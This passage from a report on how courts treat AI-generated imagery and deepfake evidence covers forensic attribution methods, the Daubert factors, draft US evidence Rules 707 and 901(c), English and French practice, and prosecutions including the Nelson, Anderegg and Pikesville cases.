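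OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a US draft standard, allows "inconclusive" as a result. It also distinguishes alteration from manipulation, which misrepresents what the picture shows. A picture that a phone app has compressed is altered but not necessarily manipulated.

A detector's score alone does not meet these requirements. Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, an article based on Amped Software's workflow, recommends treating the score as a lead and comparing it with metadata, compression traces, shadows and reflections. Camera matching has a similar problem. CSAFE's *Score-Based Likelihood Ratios for Camera Device Identification* (2022) notes that current methods do not quantify the strength of the evidence, and proposes converting their scores into likelihood ratios. The conversion requires knowing how often a given score occurs for pictures from the same camera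 and from different cameras.

Laboratories can test whether an automated system's likelihood ratios are trustworthy with the log likelihood ratio cost, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues review in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*. This measure penalises a system most heavily for large ratios that favour the wrong proposition. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1.

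Device examinations need a different kind of check. NIST explains that forensic software tends to make systematic errors, which recur whenever a particular condition arises. A program might read one version of a chat database perfectly and misread every date in the next, so an average error rate would be misleading for both. The examiner should instead test the tool on known data from the same version.

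### Wording for each level

The following statements use the invented headteacher case and the scale for England and Wales. Each keeps to one level.

1. **Synthetic or not:** "The mismatched shadows and compression traces are more probable if somebody used an AI tool to alter the headteacher's hands than if this is an unaltered photograph. This opinion rests on the examiner's experience, and ordinary editing software could leave similar traces."
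2. **Model:** "The classifier's result is hundreds of times more probable if SDXL or a model derived from it made the picture than if one of the unrelated models tested did. It does not help to choose between SDXL and its derivatives. The test did not cover other generators."
3. **Service:** "The picture's hash matches a file that the website's database lists as an output at 18:04:49 UTC on 8 June. In the examiner's experience, this is much more probable if the website generated the picture than if a customer uploaded it."
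4. **Account:** "The database links that output to an account with Mrs Hale's email address and payment card. This is a statement about the account and not about who used it."
5. **Person:** "The browser history is slightly more probable if the son entered the prompt than if the lodger did, because somebody opened the son's school email in the same browser 91 seconds before the login. This opinion rests on the examiner's experience. All three residents could use the laptop, which may have stayed signed in to that email. The examiner has not considered anybody else."

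If a suspect refuses to give an account of events, the Forensic Science Regulator generally expects the expert to choose a reasonable alternative explanation, make clear that it did not come from the suspect, and offer to revisit the opinion if the defence proposes another. If the son later says that a friend was using the laptop, the comparison with the lodger no longer addresses the dispute, and the examiner has to reassess the findings.

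## How this evidence has fared in court

A jury hears an expert's opinion, even one as carefully worded as those about Mrs Hale's laptop, only if the judge admits it. Courts apply stricter tests to an opinion, such as "SDXL or a model derived from it made this picture", than to a record, such as a provider's log of a prompt. Prosecutors in AI misuse cases have so far relied mainly on records, messages and admissions, so judges have rarely had to rule on such opinions.

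### Expert opinions and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert in federal court to show that it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Testimony based on a good laboratory result can fail the last requirement. For example, a classifier may work well on original files from 25 generators but badly on the recompressed repost that the examiner had.

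To assess reliability, judges usually start from five factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. Judges can admit evidence from a method that does poorly on one factor. Some states, including New York and Washington, use the older *Frye* test, which is based only on general acceptance.

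| Daubert factor | Model fingerprint | Watermark | Provider log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anyone can try a method on pictures of known origin | Outsiders can try a public detector but not inspect it | The provider can send a known request and check the entry |
| Peer review | Many papers, but rarely on the exact version in the case | Papers on some systems, not necessarily on the public detector | Little, and courts seldom ask for it |
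| Error rate | Differs greatly between generators | 0.1 per cent false alarms in Google's own test of one version; OpenAI gives no figure | No single rate, because errors come from particular faults such as a wrong clock |
| Standards | No agreed threshold or set of reference pictures | Each provider sets its own threshold | Access controls, audit trails and retention schedules |
| General acceptance | Weak where somebody may have tampered | Fact-checkers use them; little courtroom history | Strong |

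The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy with fingerprints, because it depends on whether the true generator was among the candidates. A closed-set figure, such as the 98.9 per cent that Livne and colleagues reported, does not give the judge an error rate for a case in which the operator could have used any generator. The other side can also quote Yao and Juarez's conclusion that none of the methods they tested is ready for forensic use where somebody may have tampered with the evidence.

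A narrow claim has a better chance in court. If police find a model file on a suspect's disk, the examiner can use comparable reference pictures to test whether the disputed picture came from that model or from one of a few named alternatives. The examiner then measures the error rate under conditions close to those of the case.

Even an accurate watermark detector can be challenged in court, because the defence cannot examine it. In *86% fake* (2026), Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, a digital forensics specialist and two lawyers, warn that a proprietary detector that gives a confidence score but no audit trail is open to challenge under Rule 702. They add that such scores often don't account for other explanations, such as compression, and that a detector's results may change as its developers update it. Results can also depend on how the file was prepared, as the ElevenLabs detector's contradictory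 results for the Biden robocall showed. An examiner therefore needs to keep the exact file tested and record the date and, if possible, the detector's version.

A provider could send an engineer to explain its detector, but disclosing too much about how it works would help forgers. It may be easier for the provider to search its records for the original output, and if it finds that, the prosecution would have little need for the watermark.

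### Why logs usually need no expert

Rule 702 generally does not apply to log entries because they are records, not opinions. Prosecutors can offer a provider's logs as business records, with a written certificate from someone at the company who knows how it keeps them. In a letter published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the Justice Department says courts routinely admit user activity logs, file metadata and data extracted from phones without an expert. The department cites *United States v. Williams* (2023), in which the Fifth Circuit noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted extractions made with Cellebrite, a common police tool, without expert testimony.

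The letter makes an exception for opinions that a gap in a system log indicates deletion, which the department usually presents under Rule 702. The surviving entries can therefore be admitted as records, but prosecutors need an expert to tell the jury why others are missing. In the headteacher case, that expert would have to show how the browser numbers its history entries and whether a crash could also skip 12 numbers.

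### Authentication under Rule 901

Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to accept an exhibit as what the party claims, which is a lower threshold than Rule 702 sets. Prosecutors in a typical misuse case can meet it easily because they present the fake as a fake. They have to show that the file came from the defendant's laptop or the victim's phone, and a hash with a certificate can establish this.

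Authentication is harder when one side offers a recording as genuine and the other calls it AI-generated. The committee's papers describe several such disputes, and the table shows what persuaded the judges.

| Case | Who alleged a fake | What the judge relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa, 2026 | Defendant | Circumstantial evidence, and no evidence of fabrication | Video admitted |
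| *United States v. Martinez*, California, 2026 | Defendant challenging wiretaps | The government's ability to show that its recording system was accurate | Request to inspect the equipment refused |
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada, 2026 | Man suing a casino | Sworn statements about the original files, a forensic analyst's report and the judge's own viewing | Claim of alteration rejected |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia, 2026 | Defendant in a contract dispute | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Recording authenticated |
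| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, California, 2025 | The judge became suspicious | Comparison with a genuine video, and metadata naming an implausible phone | Case dismissed as a penalty |

None of these rulings depended on a detector's score or identified the model used to make a recording. *Burnley* shows the weakness of the current threshold, since a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker. *Mendones* was an easy case because the person in the video spoke in a monotone and the mouth did not match the words. The judge said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse the plaintiffs' other exhibits.

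New York's highest court took a stricter line in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026, ruling 4–3 that recordings in a child protection case were inadmissible. The recordings came from a hacked security camera, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. Lexipol, a company that trains police, notes that officers matched the room and objects in the videos to the family's home but never found the videos on the family's devices. The majority reasoned that matching details prove little because most faked videos borrow them from real places, and it pointed to the technical skill of someone who had held the files. Judge Madeline Singas objected in dissent that nobody had produced evidence of a forgery.

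An investigator who has only a repost could meet the same objection. The original file on the camera, or the camera company's record of the upload, would have answered it better than the furniture could. Courts elsewhere may be more forgiving. In Ontario, the judge in *R. v. Medow* (2025) accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage, according to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

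### Proposed Rule 707 and the draft deepfake rule

A police officer could upload a picture to a company's public checking page and tell the jury that the page reported a watermark, without being able to explain how the detector works. Rule 702 may not apply because the officer is not testifying as an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin identifies this gap in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). No evidence rule squarely prevents a victim or officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

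The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the Justice Department argued that nobody had shown a need for the rule.

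On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a redraft that covers only products of artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. An accompanying note advises judges to consider whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether the result can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have access. A secret watermark detector would do badly on the last two points unless its owner cooperated.

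The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on evidence that one party says generative AI fabricated. It would work in two steps:

1. The party alleging a fake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough.
2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

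Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a disputed video is now usually enough to get it before the jury, but it would seldom be enough under the second step. At the committee's May meeting, a member asked how anyone could satisfy the first step if AI fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, suggested evidence about where the item came from on a particular device or how it fits with genuine items. For example, an examiner could show that a supposed phone video has no entry in the phone's media database.

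The draft would not help a defendant whose prosecutors already admit that the images are artificial because, as Capra explained, it concerns items offered as something they are not. The Justice Department thought the draft was not ready and feared that it would encourage claims of fakery and delay trials.

Furman reports that the committee chose to wait partly because federal judges have seen few such disputes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 45 per cent of judges replied, and only 15 of those 931 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Among the judges who had not, 82 per cent said they would demand some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, which largely matches the draft's first step.

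The committee planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* gives notice of its 15 October 2026 meeting. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described warnings from OpenAI and Meta about AI-generated evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project.

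Neither rule is in force or close to taking effect. Under the committee's timetable, Rule 901(c) could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 if publication had followed the May meeting. With a year's delay, the earliest likely date is December 2029.

### England and Wales, and France

England and Wales have no direct equivalent of Rule 702. Judges admit expert evidence if it would help the jury, the expert is competent and impartial, and the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Practice directions for the criminal courts list factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, other experts' review of the method and any departure from established practice. These overlap heavily with the Daubert factors, so a judge would ask much the same questions about a model attribution's error rate. A statutory code in force since October 2023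 adds quality requirements for the forensic activities it covers, and examiners must declare whether they comply.

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a defence that disputes a provider's logs has to point to a specific reason for doubt. The presumption became controversial after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using data from its faulty Horizon accounting system. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the law. A prosecutor who relies on an unfamiliar AI provider's logs has good reason to obtain the audit trail as well.

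French criminal courts filter evidence much less at the start. Article 427 of the code of criminal procedure generally allows an offence to be proved by any means, and judges decide according to their personal conviction, using only evidence the parties could debate before them. The court or an investigating judge can appoint an expert, usually from an official list, and the parties can ask for further work or a second opinion. A weak fingerprint match could therefore enter the case file but carry very little weight. These rules apply to the Paris case against CFake's alleged administrator.

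### No known ruling on a named AI model

No reported decision appears to have admitted or excluded an AI detector's score or an expert's attribution of a picture, recording or text to a specific AI model. Trial judges often rule orally or without publishing their reasons, so some decisions may have gone unnoticed. The closest AI ruling is *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), in which the judge in a murder case excluded phone video that AI software had sharpened, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique.

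Model fingerprinting borrowed its method from camera identification by sensor noise, which is a closer scientific precedent. After a *Daubert* challenge in *United States v. Railey* (2011), a federal court in Alabama allowed FBI testimony that used sensor noise to link pictures to a camera.

The method was strong on testing and error rate. In 2009 Goljan and colleagues tested it on more than a million Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras. At the threshold they used, it matched about one in 40,000 pictures to the wrong camera and missed about 2.4 per cent of correct matches. No comparable study exists for model fingerprints, and test collections cover only a small fraction of the available models.

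A model fingerprint is also weaker evidence of who made a picture, because it points to software that millions of people may use, while sensor noise can point to one physical camera and so help identify its owner. This would limit the value of a fingerprint match even if a judge followed *Railey* and admitted it. Camera identification itself now needs fresh testing, because Klier and Baier found false matches between AI pictures and unrelated phones.

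National Law Review's *Artificial Doubt* (2025) describes a similar history for digital photographs. In *State v. Swinton* (2004), Connecticut's Supreme Court required a strong showing of accuracy for computer-generated images used in a forensic comparison, but by the 2010s courts routinely accepted digital photographs unless someone alleged specific tampering. Model attribution may not follow the same path, because no witness can confirm the model by looking at a fingerprint, the way a witness can confirm that a photograph shows the scene.

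### Anderegg and Prater

In May 2024 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg for producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children, and for sending some to a minor. According to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, the case began when Instagram reported his account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, that investigators recovered the prompts from the devices where he stored the images, and that he described his use of the program in messages to a 15-year-old.

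If Anderegg ran the model on his own computer, as the stored files suggest, no provider would have had the prompts. Prosecutors did not announce that he had deleted anything or that an examiner had matched the images to the model. They had little need for such a match because they had the prompts, the images and his messages.

The main dispute so far has been constitutional. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge left the other charges in place, and the government appealed.

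Cody Prater of Ohio lost a similar argument when the court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect his receipt and possession of obscene AI-generated material depicting child abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. In February 2026 a jury convicted him on four counts, covering both AI-generated imagery and recordings of real children. Trial evidence showed that he had used an AI program to turn text prompts into images. The department did not name the program, explain how investigators found him or mention any test of which model had made the images. He faced 15 to 40 years in prison on the most serious charges.

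Prater's conviction is a limited test of AI evidence because recordings of real children supported separate charges. Jurors could have convicted him of those without forming a view on any AI model.

### Hugh Nelson

Hugh Nelson of Bolton, England, sold sexual imagery of children that he made from ordinary photographs supplied by his customers. He used 3D modelling software with an AI function for transferring faces. In *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* (Rackham, 2025), a media officer at Greater Manchester Police says the National Crime Agency came across him during an investigation into AI and child exploitation. He traded under a pseudonym, and police identified him by tracing his customers' payments.

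The software was new to the investigators, so they asked its developers, who showed them which traces in the code would reveal use of the face-transfer plugin. This helped police establish that a particular image had started from a photograph of a real child, even when they could not find the photograph. The test detected use of the tool from the tool's own files, not from a statistical pattern in the finished picture.

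Nelson's chats with customers mattered even more because they often showed what a picture had been made from. Under the approach agreed with prosecutors, police could treat a cartoon-like picture as an indecent photograph, the more serious category, only if they could link it to a real photograph. Rackham reports that 1,807 pictures Nelson had made met this test, along with 119 he had distributed in eight chats. Another 1,391 pictures on his devices stayed in the less serious category because police could not trace a source photograph. Nelson was still convicted, but the missing records limited what police could prove about those pictures.

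Nelson pleaded guilty. In October 2024 the judge gave him an extended sentence of 24 years, with 18 in prison and six on licence. Rackham calls the case a landmark that is now "stated case law". That probably overstates its legal force, since a Crown Court case that ends in a guilty plea does not bind other courts. Prosecutors can still use it as a model.

The same force has helped set up a national pilot of AI detection tools, which police tried on finished cases. The results were mixed, and Rackham still recommends looking closely at features such as shadows. A detector with mixed results on finished cases is unlikely to persuade a judge when the evidence is disputed.

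### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Teachers had received it by email from an account that hid its owner's name. Baltimore County police linked the account to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, through its recovery phone number and network records. Eiswert had been looking into Darien's handling of school money, which police saw as a possible motive for Darien. The school's network logs also showed that Darien had searched for AI tools.

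Two outside experts examined the recording. One found traces of AI-generated content that someone had later edited to add background noise. The other concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. As police summarised them, these findings addressed whether the recording was genuine and did not identify the program used to make it. They mattered more here than in the other prosecutions because the public and the school at first had reason to think Eiswert had said the words.

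Police arrested Darien in April 2024. A year later he entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. He received four months in jail for disrupting school operations. Because of the plea, no judge had to decide whether the experts' methods met Maryland's version of the Daubert test.

### A 2026 arrest in Utah

In July 2026 police in Utah arrested the co-founder of an AI company on suspicion of sexual exploitation of minors. According to the police affidavit, as reported in KSL's *AI chief technology officer accused of creating deepfakes of friends and children*, his former wife had found AI-generated imagery on his computer and in his Google Drive, and gave investigators a copy of the folders. Police then obtained a warrant for the account and found more. They say he admitted using the faces of former schoolmates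 but claimed the generator had produced images of children by accident.

The account may show who stored the files, but the claim of accident is about intent. The prompts would be the best evidence of intent, because they could show whether he asked the model to depict children or tried to avoid it. If he had deleted the prompts, even a perfect match between the files and a particular model would not settle what he intended.

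The cases described here have not yet tested such evidence well under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the government needed only probable cause to seize CFake's domains and did not have to give the site's operator a hearing.

### What tied the tool to the person

| Case | How it came to light | Deleted or hidden | Evidence tying tool to person | Test to identify the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
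| Anderegg | Report from Instagram | No deletion announced | Prompts and images on his devices, messages | None announced | Charged in 2024; judge dismissed one count, government appealed |
| Nelson | National Crime Agency investigation | Real name; many source photographs missing | Payments, chats, software traces | No statistical test; developers helped identify a plugin | Guilty plea; 24-year extended sentence |
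| Prater | Not announced | No deletion announced | Use of a text-to-image program, shown at trial | None announced | Jury conviction, 2026 |
| Pikesville | Recording spread publicly | Sender's identity | Email account, network records, searches for AI tools | Experts examined whether it was genuine; no program named | Alford plea; four months in jail |
| Utah | Former wife's report | No deletion announced | Google Drive account, alleged admissions | None announced | Arrest, July 2026 |

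In each case, ordinary records or the suspect's own words linked the material to a person. After somebody noticed the material, investigators traced an account, a payment or a device. The pictures contributed little to identifying who made them. Ordinary records also helped in the Biden robocall case, where phone records led to Steve Kramer, and in Roman Sterlingov's trial, where exchange accounts supported the disputed grouping of Bitcoin addresses.

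These cases offer less guidance on what happens when an operator destroys the evidence. None of the announcements describes a suspect who had wiped a device or shut down a service before police arrived. Nelson and Darien hid their names, but their payment and account records survived. Only the evidence in Prater's case went before a jury, as the Nelson and Darien cases ended in pleas.

### The cases nobody sees

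Prosecutors announce arrests and convictions but seldom announce that they dropped a case because the logs had expired. Published cases therefore overrepresent operators who left good records. Suppose police open 200 investigations, and in half of them the operator has erased nearly everything. Prosecutors bring charges in 60 of the 100 cases with good records and in 10 of the 100 without. Only 10 of the 70 charged cases, about 14 per cent, would then involve serious deletion, although it affected half of the investigations. Someone who studied only the charged cases would conclude that operators rarely delete evidence and that police can usually build a case when they do.

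Failures of evidence can stay hidden even after charges are filed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary, describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The material led to an indictment, which the government later had dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication emerged in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the forgery. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

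Police forces could measure the effect of deletion by recording why they close each AI misuse investigation and which records were already gone. Without such figures, published convictions show which kinds of surviving evidence can help secure a conviction, but not how often that evidence survives.
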